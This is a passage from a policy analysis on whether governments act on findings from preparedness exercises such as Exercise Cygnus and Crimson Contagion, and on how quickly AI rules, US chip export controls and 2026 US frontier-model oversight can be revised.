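The European Commission gets some of its advice on such questions from a separate ethics group. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* presents that group's work. A second panel widens the discussion, but its members have no more right than the engineers to choose on the public's behalf. It would be better for the experts to publish the probability and likely effects of each option, and for a minister to explain publicly how she weighed them. If the experts put the chance at 30 per cent and she still lets the release go ahead, voters can at least see that she made the decision.

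These designs can be combined. For the United States, the quickest start would probably be a protected foresight team inside CAISI, with a few members cleared to work with the intelligence agencies and an outside panel to review its forecasts annually. Whichever design a government chooses, it should include a deadline like the one in the EU's alert, which gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete warning to decide whether to act. Mahmood's quarterly report would reach some of the most powerful people in Washington, but none of them would have to answer it.

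## Whether governments act on what exercises show

*Uptake* is a change in a plan, budget, rule or authority that somebody can trace to a particular finding. For example, if a blackout exercise finds that nobody can order early access for grid operators, uptake would be a regulation that gives one official that power, with a memo citing the finding. Attendance, praise and "raised awareness" don't count as uptake, although they may come before it, because a minister can attend an exercise and call it sobering without changing anything.

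Tracing a policy change to an exercise's finding matters because governments change policies all the time. Suppose a ministry adopts about a third of the recommendations it receives, whatever their source. If it adopts 7 of the 21 that come from an exercise, the exercise may have had no special influence. The best evidence of influence is a document written at the time that cites the finding as the reason for the change. A participant's later recollection is weaker evidence, and a resemblance between the finding and a later policy is weaker still.

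Pandemic exercises are the best documented, because COVID-19 arrived soon after two large ones and official investigators then examined what had been done with the lessons.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people spent three days rehearsing Britain's response to an influenza pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved nations, the health service, six prisons and eight of the 42 local groups that plan for emergencies. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the exercise was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. It centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

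The organisers recorded 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand fast enough. Officials relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu instead of the plans. The health service intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a lot of support to take them. Overall, the exercise report described Britain's preparedness as "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

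| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A sub-committee of ministers discusses pandemic flu without mentioning that overall judgment, and never meets again |
| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the programme lacks resources |
| Early 2018 | The board misses its deadline for finishing the work |
| April 2018 | Two ministers promise a further update in early 2019 |
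| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets as COVID-19 spreads |

In June 2020 the government judged that it had fully addressed eight lessons, partly addressed six and was still working on eight, according to an analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The pandemic was five months old by then, so fewer may have been complete when the virus arrived. The health department said in answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the lessons had "informed our preparedness", which would be true even if it had acted on only one of them.

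The exercise did lead to one important change. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) found that officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill after Cygnus, and that this draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the act in March 2020, within a week of its introduction. This is uptake in the strict sense, since an outside auditor traced the law back to the exercise through the draft bill.

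Officials mostly blamed the unfinished work on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took 56 of the 94 staff in the secretariat that coordinates emergency planning. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. The inquiry also heard that at least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to set other work aside, so a plan that didn't allow for interruptions was unlikely to be finished.

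Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had left the country "match fit" because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. The Inquiry also heard that the operation had improved medicine stockpiles and officials' knowledge of supply chains. Brexit planning probably helped parts of the response, but it did not address the social care lessons that the government had yet to act on.

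Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. People outside government would have struggled to correct him, because the association that represents local councils obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. The Inquiry also blamed staff turnover, blurred responsibilities and the use of jargon to disguise unfinished tasks.

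Acting on all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in Britain's preparations. Cygnus assumed an influenza pandemic and started in week seven, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. None of the exercises that the Inquiry examined had tested lockdowns or mass contact tracing. The Inquiry believes Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its past exercises. That seems right for hospitals and care homes, but better follow-up could not have provided lessons about measures that the exercises had not tested.

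### Crimson Contagion

The US health department, HHS, ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion in 2019. A City of Chicago presentation (2019) lists an internal tabletop exercise in January, a regional one in April, a federal seminar in May and a four-day exercise from 13 to 16 August. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China. HuffPost, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill.

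The Government Accountability Office's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) reports the main findings. Participants could not tell which agency was in charge, partly because laws and policies conflicted. States didn't know how to ask for federal supplies or where to send information. The exercise also showed that supplies of protective equipment and ventilators might not meet demand in a global pandemic.

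Nobody has published a count of how many of these problems the government had fixed by January 2020. HHS and FEMA told GAO that COVID-19 arrived before they could act. This is a better excuse than the British one, since Britain had had more than three years to act. HHS had a draft after-action report in October 2019 and dated the final version January 2020, the month the first American case appeared.

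The excuse is weaker for long-standing problems. GAO identified 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, and examined in detail 19 after-action reports on exercises and real outbreaks. Of the 155 weaknesses that involved more than one agency, 106 concerned coordination or information sharing, areas where Crimson Contagion also revealed problems. However, GAO didn't check what had happened to each recommendation, so some of the older ones may have been carried out.

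Rewriting a plan counts as acting on an exercise, but only another test can show whether the new plan solves the problem. In 2017 the government revised its main plan for biological incidents, and officials told GAO that they had drawn on exercises about anthrax and SARS as well as on real outbreaks. In 2019 the Crimson Contagion exercise showed that the revised plan did not adequately explain how the government would organise itself if HHS was in charge. Then in March 2020 FEMA took over the response to COVID-19, although past exercises were based on the assumption that it wouldn't lead such a response.

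### Exercises said to have changed policy

The 1983 nuclear wargame Proud Prophet is the usual example of a government acting on an exercise. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part, so its findings reached people with the power to act on them. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who was also involved, later wrote that American leaders stopped talking about limited nuclear strikes after the game.

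But President Reagan had said in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Other events in 1983 may have made American leaders more cautious, including a NATO exercise in November that some Soviet officials reportedly mistook for preparations for an attack. Proud Prophet may well have changed Weinberger's mind, but to show that it changed policy, historians would need a revised war plan or a memo that cites the game.

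Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise on computer attacks, has a better claim to have influenced policy. A team from the National Security Agency broke into Pentagon networks without warning the people who ran them, and showed on paper how attackers could cut off electricity to American cities. The exercise revealed that nobody was in charge of defending all the military's networks. The Pentagon created a task force for that job in December 1998, but only after teenage hackers had broken into its computers that February. Those intrusions made it harder to keep arguing about who should be in charge. Military histories usually credit both the exercise and the intrusions for the task force.

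### Finland's duty to respond

Finland ensures that parliament responds to the government's foresight work, even if no action follows. Since 1993, the government has sent parliament a report on the future once each electoral term. The Committee for the Future, which has 17 members of parliament and became permanent in 2000, prepares parliament's reply. Ministers therefore have to put their long-term views on record, and politicians from other parties have to read them.

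The committee does not normally handle bills or budgets, so the exchange can end with two documents and no change in policy. Nor is the committee responsible for all of Finland's preparedness. The emergency stockpile of protective equipment that Finland opened in March 2020, which foreign newspapers praised as a sign of the country's foresight, came from a separate supply system with roots in the Cold War. For a security ministry, the useful part of the Finnish model is the obligation to reply, which would work better if each reply had to state which plan or budget would change.

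### What would count as uptake from AI exercises

Most of what is known about the influence of AI exercises describes activity rather than changes in policy. RAND's totals of runs and player hours measure participation. The British government describes its AI scenarios as widely used, and its health department has adapted the 2026 set, but a department can test a policy against scenarios without changing it. To show that the scenarios influenced policy, the department would have to name a change it made, such as a contract revised to let it switch AI suppliers, and the scenario that revealed the need for it.

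Here, a resemblance between a recommendation and a later policy is especially weak evidence that one led to the other. American participants wanted the government to be able to assess AI models for itself, and in June 2026 an executive order gave the National Security Agency a role in that work. Researchers, companies and members of Congress had been asking for similar things, so the order might have looked the same if RAND had never run an exercise. An unusual recommendation is easier to trace. If a government set up physical shutdown switches for robots, for example, *Robot Insurgency* would be one of the few plausible sources.

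An evaluation of the British scenarios would not be difficult. The Government Office for Science could ask every department that used them to list the policies it tested, the changes it made and the documents that record the reasons. For comparison, it should also ask departments that didn't use the scenarios what they changed over the same period.

### Do governments need a crisis?

The mixed record suggests a more pessimistic view, in which governments change course after disasters and exercises make little difference. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, applies a version of this view to international agreements on AI. It argues that the obstacles are political rather than a lack of foresight. The United States and China both want to win, smaller countries want access to the technology,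 and international bodies cannot enforce anything. Better-designed summits won't change those interests, but a disaster might, by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

Their historical examples include the Chernobyl accident, which led to international conventions on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Basel III rules for banks. After the crisis, governments built a system of triggers in which regulators score the largest banks, and those above certain thresholds automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* similarly warns that meaningful cooperation on AI may become feasible only after serious incidents.

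South Korea had an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015, and afterwards built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Britain held an exercise about MERS, called Alice, in February 2016, but its health department later paused work on East Asian quarantine methods to make room for other priorities. The comparison is rough because the countries differ in many other ways, but in this case a real outbreak produced capacity that an exercise did not.

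Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for crises rather than wait for them. In their account, crises speed up the use of existing institutions and procedures but rarely create new ones. After the crash, the central banks, finance ministries and G20 already existed and could act. The opportunity for change also passes quickly, as attention moves on and opponents regroup, and countries that arrive unprepared have the new rules imposed on them. The paper therefore recommends drafting treaties in advance and giving AI security institutes a formal role in crises, with trigger conditions agreed beforehand.

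The Coronavirus Act supports this argument. The exercise led to no law in 2017, but it left a draft that Parliament could pass within days once it suddenly wanted one. The official with the power stations might benefit in the same way from an unsigned order to grid operators. If ministers ignore it this year, she can still give it to them an hour after the first blackout.

Prepared plans can also lead a government in the wrong direction. In 2020, Britain's only pandemic strategy was nine years old, written for influenza, and mainly about coping with deaths rather than preventing infections. A frightened cabinet will probably use whatever plan it already has, so someone has to keep checking that the plan still fits.

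The evidence for the crisis theory is also prone to selection bias. Chernobyl and the financial crash are memorable partly because large reforms followed, and disasters that changed nothing would be much harder to list. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that some crises produce no reform, and they include COVID-19 as a cautionary case. Their argument is also strongest for treaties between rivals. A British ministry doesn't need China's agreement to put in writing who may call the grid operators.

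### Making uptake checkable

Four practices would let outsiders see whether a government has acted: a named owner for each finding, a deadline, a published response and a repeat exercise. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from cases where they were missing, which is weaker than evidence that they work.

The owner of a finding has to be a person with authority over everyone who must act on it. Cygnus had a board with two chairs from two departments, but the board still went a year without meeting. In the United States, 225 of the 507 findings that GAO analysed involved at least two federal departments, but each agency head was responsible only for fixes within that agency. Officials from four departments told GAO that no mechanism ensured agencies carried out the other fixes. For the grid, the energy minister could own the finding about early access, provided the cyber security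 agency had to answer to her on it.

A deadline does little if missing it has no consequences, as the readiness board showed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, an action plan that names who will take each step. Britain's next big pandemic exercise, Pegasus, has already shown how such deadlines can be missed. Parallel Parliament (2025) records a ministerial statement that the three main days took place on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. Three months from the last of these, the report would have been due at the end of January 2026.

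Instead, the government added a recovery phase, which a minister said was planned for summer 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report in winter 2026. Recovery deserves its own exercise, and the strategy already draws on early findings from Pegasus. But if each new phase resets the reporting deadline, organisers can postpone bad news indefinitely. A separate deadline for each phase would be safer.

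Publication lets outsiders check what a government says it has done. In June 2025 the UK Government (2025) updated its progress on the Inquiry's recommendations and marked the one on regular preparedness reports as closed, a specific claim that anyone can now dispute. The Inquiry thinks publishing the earlier exercises might have prompted others to press for action, though it can't know. But people may admit fewer mistakes if they expect them to be made public. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also list fear of legal liability among the barriers to useful after-action reports.

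The Inquiry's rule exempts exercises that involve national security, which would cover many of those on AI. A ministry could still publish how many findings it had accepted, how many it had finished acting on and how many had missed their deadlines, and give the details to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. Publishing these numbers in 2019 would have embarrassed the government but revealed nothing about its hospitals to an enemy.

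Of the four, a repeat exercise is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, because participants either can or can't do what they failed to do before. But on its own it only reveals the problem again. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly raised problems with testing, isolation and hospital capacity. The Inquiry wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, but a three-year gap would be far too long for AI at its recent pace. A two-hour tabletop exercise is cheap enough to run twice a year. The official could change the attack each time but always ask who can order early access and how long it takes to reach them.

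## Rules that can be changed quickly, and the case for stable ones

If the second exercise of the year shows that the official still cannot reach anyone with the power to order early access, somebody has to change a rule. How long that takes depends on the kind of rule. In AI policy, "real time" means anything from days to months.

Suppose a regulation gives grid operators four weeks' early access to every model that exploits at least 20 per cent of the flaws in the private grid test. If criminals caused a blackout with a weaker model, lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would be recalibration, because it changes only the threshold and keeps the aim. Banning the release of models that meet the threshold would be a new policy. Ordering operators to disconnect their systems during an attack would be emergency action, which should end when the attack does. If a storm brought down power lines,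 doubling the early access period the next day would be mere reaction, because the storm is not evidence about AI.

Ministers may be tempted to call all of these changes recalibration, because the word sounds technical and attracts less scrutiny. To test whether the label fits, reviewers can ask whether anyone could have written down beforehand what evidence would justify the change.

### How fast each instrument works

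A US president can change policy within days by signing an executive order. The order tells federal agencies how to use their existing powers but can't give them new ones, and courts can block it. Agencies then usually need weeks or months to carry out the instructions. Presidents can also revoke orders quickly. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A later president could do the same to Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on frontier models.

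US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue a final version, a process that often takes more than a year. With an *interim final rule*, an agency puts the rule into force first and takes comments afterwards. It usually has to show good cause for this, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the normal procedure and from the usual form of court review. The rule may take months or years to write, but it can take effect within days once the text is ready. The agency can then leave the interim version in force indefinitely.

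The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations through a *delegated act*, which adjusts details of a law without reopening the whole law. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. They can reject the change but not amend it. Including drafting, the process would realistically take six months to a year, which could be too slow. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months, a model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations would need only an eighth as many two years later, and would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk under the Act. The Commission can still individually designate such a model as posing a systemic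 risk.

Legislators can also write a review date into a law. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to check once a year whether its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. The reviewer must look at the rule again but can decide to leave it alone.

California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, applies this idea to definitions. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update terms such as "frontier model", which the law defines by a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The department must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a new definition would cover them. The legislature would then have to pass an amendment to make any recommended change. A change recommended in January 2027 would probably take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted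 to make the bill urgent.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. Sunset clauses protect the public from emergency powers that outlast the emergency, but they can also let useful laws expire. The US law that shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute. Grid operators and other companies had less legal protection for warning each other about attacks until Congress revived the law six weeks later, in November.

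### Four years of chip export controls

The United States has used interim final rules most heavily to limit China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these controls.

| Date | Change | What prompted it | Did it correct an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for selling the most powerful AI chips to China | Concern about military uses of AI | No, it was a new policy |
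| October 2023 | A new way of measuring chips, and licences for Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad | Chips redesigned to stay under the limits | Yes |
| January 2025 | Licences for AI chips worldwide | Fear of diversion through other countries | It addressed a real gap, but very broadly |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the January rule | A new administration, and protests from industry and allies | It removed a burden and created confusion |
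| September 2025 | Restrictions extended to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Blacklisted companies could buy through affiliates | Yes, for six weeks |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | A trade bargain with China | No |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for some chips sold to China | President Trump's decision to allow sales | Only if the earlier aim was wrong |
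| May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 licences still apply | Doubt about sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Yes, a misunderstanding |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese firms remotely | A long-known gap, then a scandal at Nvidia | Yes, but late |

The October 2022 rule covered chips that were both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of its restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-speed condition and based the rule on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. The second measure was meant to stop companies from getting around the limit by dividing one large chip into several small ones. This was recalibration in the strict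 sense, but the A800 had been on sale for 11 months by then.

The 2023 changes also extended licensing requirements for chipmaking equipment beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies had to comply with the equipment rule from 17 November, a month before BIS stopped accepting comments on 18 December.

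In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It let close allies buy chips fairly freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept the restrictions on China. It also covered the parameters of closed models, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted. The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

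The long lead time made the rule relatively easy to abandon, but BIS did not replace it. Quartz (2026) reports that the announcement opened a possible loophole for Chinese AI companies to obtain advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A licence requirement from 2023 already covered those sales. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement had remained in force. BIS also let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). BIS could have prevented a year of doubt by publishing, with its May 2025 announcement, a clear list of the older rules that were still in force.

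The affiliates rule was in force for even less time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, with the option of extending the suspension. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China agreed in exchange to suspend new export controls on rare earths and to license exports of several important minerals to US users. The bargain may have been worthwhile, but it did not depend on a finding that affiliates had become less risky.

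The January 2026 rule moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50 per cent of the amount shipped for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). If American customers have received a million of a given chip, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau, so the cap adjusts to sales without a new rule. The rule also requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment and buyers to screen for unauthorised remote users. But the move to case-by-case review reflected a different view of whether China should have these chips, so it was a new policy presented as an adjustment to licensing.

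### The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when BIS advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, a position it repeated in 2014.

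The new rule narrows the gap by controlling the chips rather than the cloud service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between two buildings.

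BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800, and the threshold is about 760 of these chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would take a little over six months to perform the 10²⁵ calculations in the EU's threshold. Somebody will need to revisit the chip threshold, because better training methods will let a customer build a more capable model with the same 760 chips.

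The rule was the first policy response to an ongoing scandal involving Nvidia, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury secretary had also accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed.

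But officials had taken more than a week to devise the rule, and they had known for years about the gap it corrected. A bill to control remote access had already passed the House of Representatives, and the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as overdue and suggested that it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably helped determine when officials issued the rule.

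It also shifted control over the drafting. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Bypassing a reluctant agency may save time, but it may also exclude staff who know which definitions will cause trouble. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements are contestable.

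The same rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Announcing non-enforcement had been quick, but formal repeal took another 18 months.

### The argument for fast revision

People who want rules revised more quickly rely on three claims: that AI capabilities advance faster than ordinary rule-making, that useful evidence arrives in time to act on, and that outdated rules do more harm than frequent changes.

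There is good evidence that AI capabilities advance faster than governments make rules. The AI Act took 40 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Even at METR's slowest measured rate, the length of software tasks that models can complete would double about six times in that period. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports that 81 per cent of the European experts who answered thought it likely or very likely that, over the next ten years, AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up.

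Advances in AI affect some parts of a law much more than others. A definition based on computing power can be obsolete in two years, whereas a duty to restore electricity within a day of a cyberattack doesn't depend on how capable the attacker's model is. One expert in the study objected that lawmakers need not rewrite a law for every new model, because the law sets out values that new technology has to fit. Legislators can therefore put the duty in a statute and let a regulator set the computing threshold.

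Ordinary rule-making is also slow so that people have time to find mistakes. Comments on the remote-access rule are due by 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February, to obtain licences. BIS would have 29 days between the two deadlines to read the comments and correct the rule. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres as key issues for comment, and companies have useful technical knowledge about both. A regulator could avoid some of this problem by consulting in advance on how it will calculate a threshold and on the range within which it may move the threshold. It could then change the number quickly without reopening the method.

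#### Whether evidence arrives in time

In the chip cases, officials often had the evidence long before they made a decision. BIS could see the A800 on the market 11 months before it changed the rule, and it had described the cloud gap in a 2009 opinion. Faster legal instruments would not have helped while officials were unwilling to use the ones they had. Tang reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions related to Megaspeed to protect relations with China.

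Evidence on AI models is harder to obtain, and whoever holds it gains influence over the rule. The Commerce Department had to ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Anthropic decided which evidence readers could see in METR's assessment of its research. If a regulator revises a threshold every three months, a company has four chances a year to supply figures that suit it, while a small civil society group may not have the staff to respond once. Compulsory reporting and independent tests would make quick revision safer, because the regulator could check a company's account against other evidence.

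A vivid incident can distort decisions. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear reactors in the autumn of 2010, then shut the oldest ones in March 2011, within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan. The tsunami had revealed little about German reactors, which don't face tsunamis of that size. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that the phase-out after Fukushima cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly through deaths from the air pollution of fossil-fuel plants. Germans also had long-standing reasons to oppose nuclear power, so Fukushima was not the only cause.

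The official could face similar pressure after a blackout. She could order protection that expires after 60 days, and require anyone who wants to make it permanent to show how often such attacks occur and how many the measure would stop. An expiry date lets ministers act while people are frightened without committing the country to that decision indefinitely.

#### Whether outdated rules cost more than frequent changes

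Each revision costs companies money because they have to change contracts, retrain staff and sometimes abandon equipment. In April 2025 the US government required licences to export Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 controls. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July it said the government would allow sales after all. An investor deciding whether to build a data centre in Malaysia has to consider that the rules may change several times before it is finished.

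Suppose, with invented numbers, that each revision costs 18 units and that the monthly harm from an outdated rule starts at zero after each revision and rises by 1 unit every month. If *K* is the cost of a revision, *c* is the monthly rise in harm and *n* is the number of months between revisions, the average monthly cost, including harm, is *K*/*n* + *cn*/2. It is lowest when *n* = √(2*K*/*c*), which here is six months, at 6 units a month. Revising every three months or once a year would cost 7.5 units a month.

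If AI progress made the rule outdated four times as fast, the best interval between reviews would only halve, to three months. If the harm grows exponentially instead of steadily, reviews should be more frequent than this formula gives. The formula also treats every revision as an improvement, which the chip sequence contradicts. The decisions of May 2025, November 2025 and January 2026 resulted more from a change of government, a trade bargain and a presidential choice than from new measurements of risk. Such changes bring the burdens of revision without necessarily making the rule fit better.

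Announcing the timetable reduces *K*, because a company can plan for a threshold that may move every January within a published range, much as it plans for changing interest rates. For dangers that require action before January, the regulator would still need an emergency power, preferably one that expires.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, propose an alternative to both early regulation and delay. They want governments to now build the ability to regulate advanced AI, but to avoid heavy rules until the need for them is clear.

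Their case rests on four assumptions. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as farming or industry did. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. Its military importance will make some government oversight unavoidable. And building the necessary institutions takes years, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late.

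Their main historical argument against detailed early rules is that governments predict technology badly. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to regulate home copying of music in advance, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the US government's lighter approach to the early internet worked better. Both examples were picked in hindsight, which weakens them as evidence.

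The policies include reporting duties for developers, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels between governments, and the ability to test models before release. Winter and Bullock also want regulatory definitions that officials can update faster than legislators can amend a statute. Bullock (2026) also recommends better hiring and contracting of AI specialists, and warns against overriding state laws too early or too broadly.

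Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money and political effort on these preparations. They argue that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted could be worth its cost. But a measure with a 5 per cent chance of working is worthwhile only if its benefits when it works are more than 20 times its cost. A team that could prevent a long national blackout might meet that standard, but another annual report probably wouldn't. Money also can't quickly end the shortage of specialists.

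Bullock accepts that his proposal would not go far enough for people who think advanced AI is already too dangerous and want restrictions now. Libertarians may fear that an agency with new powers will find excuses to use them, and he admits he can't rule out abuse. He still expects companies to benefit, because a government that understands AI is less likely to respond to public alarm with crude rules.

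One reader of Bullock's article warned that a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, which lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, may make it harder to build an expert staff that lasts from one administration to the next. Another observed that the proposal separates building a power from deciding when to use it, and that the decision is harder. For example, BIS eventually closed much of the cloud gap with its existing authority over chips, which it could have used years earlier. Agreeing on triggers in advance would make it more likely that the government uses such powers in time.

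### Enforcement and technical wording

European policymakers often try to make laws last by using *technology-neutral* wording, which regulates what a technology does without tying the rule to a particular design. Ojanen and colleagues used a *Policy Delphi*, a survey in several rounds that maps where experts disagree and why, to test how much they valued such wording. They invited 203 people in 2024 and received answers from 29. In the second round, 18 experts rated six ways of keeping the AI Act up to date, on a scale from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

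| Way of keeping the AI Act up to date | Total score (maximum 90) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 80 | 4.4 |
| Updates through delegated and implementing acts | 71 | 3.9 |
| Technology-neutral definition of AI | 65 | 3.6 |
| Risk-based approach | 65 | 3.6 |
| Standards developed with industry | 64 | 3.6 |
| National test schemes, or "sandboxes" | 61 | 3.4 |

The experts ranked enforcement clearly first and quick updating second, so they didn't regard a well-funded regulator as a substitute for adjustable rules. Several complained that European authorities had enforced the EU's data protection law weakly. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on lasting political commitment and resources than on its technical details.

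The survey measures opinion rather than which laws lasted. Only one respondent in the second round came from industry, and five were policymakers, some of whom may work for institutions that would receive the extra resources. Ojanen and colleagues doubt that this mix affected the finding on enforcement, because companies also want legal certainty. Comparing similar laws with different enforcement budgets would provide stronger evidence.

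The example of the chip controls only partly supports the experts. More investigators might have uncovered illegal diversion sooner, because those sales already required licences. But they could not have stopped a Chinese company from legally renting chips in Malaysia until someone changed the wording of the rules, because BIS's own opinions allowed it.

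## How US policy on frontier models changed in 2026

For most of 2025, no federal rule required American developers to tell the government about a new frontier model. By late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and the protection of American codes, was examining models before their release, under rules the public could not read. Most of the change came between April and August, so the case can test whether the six links from an exercise to an up-to-date policy work when a government is in a hurry.

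| Date | Event | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump repeals the Biden order that made developers report on large models | 498 days before |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model | about two months before |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of a draft order | 12 days before |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | |
| Mid-June | The Commerce Department makes Anthropic take two models offline | about two weeks after |
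| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | about four weeks after |
| 3 August | An official confirms that the framework is finished | 62 days after |
| 10 September | The framework is still unpublished | 100 days after |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a new AI task force | 124 days after |
| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished | 133 days after |

### From repeal to an unpublished framework

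The June order includes some of the same tasks as the order Trump repealed in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House fact sheet for the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still lists that repeal as an achievement.

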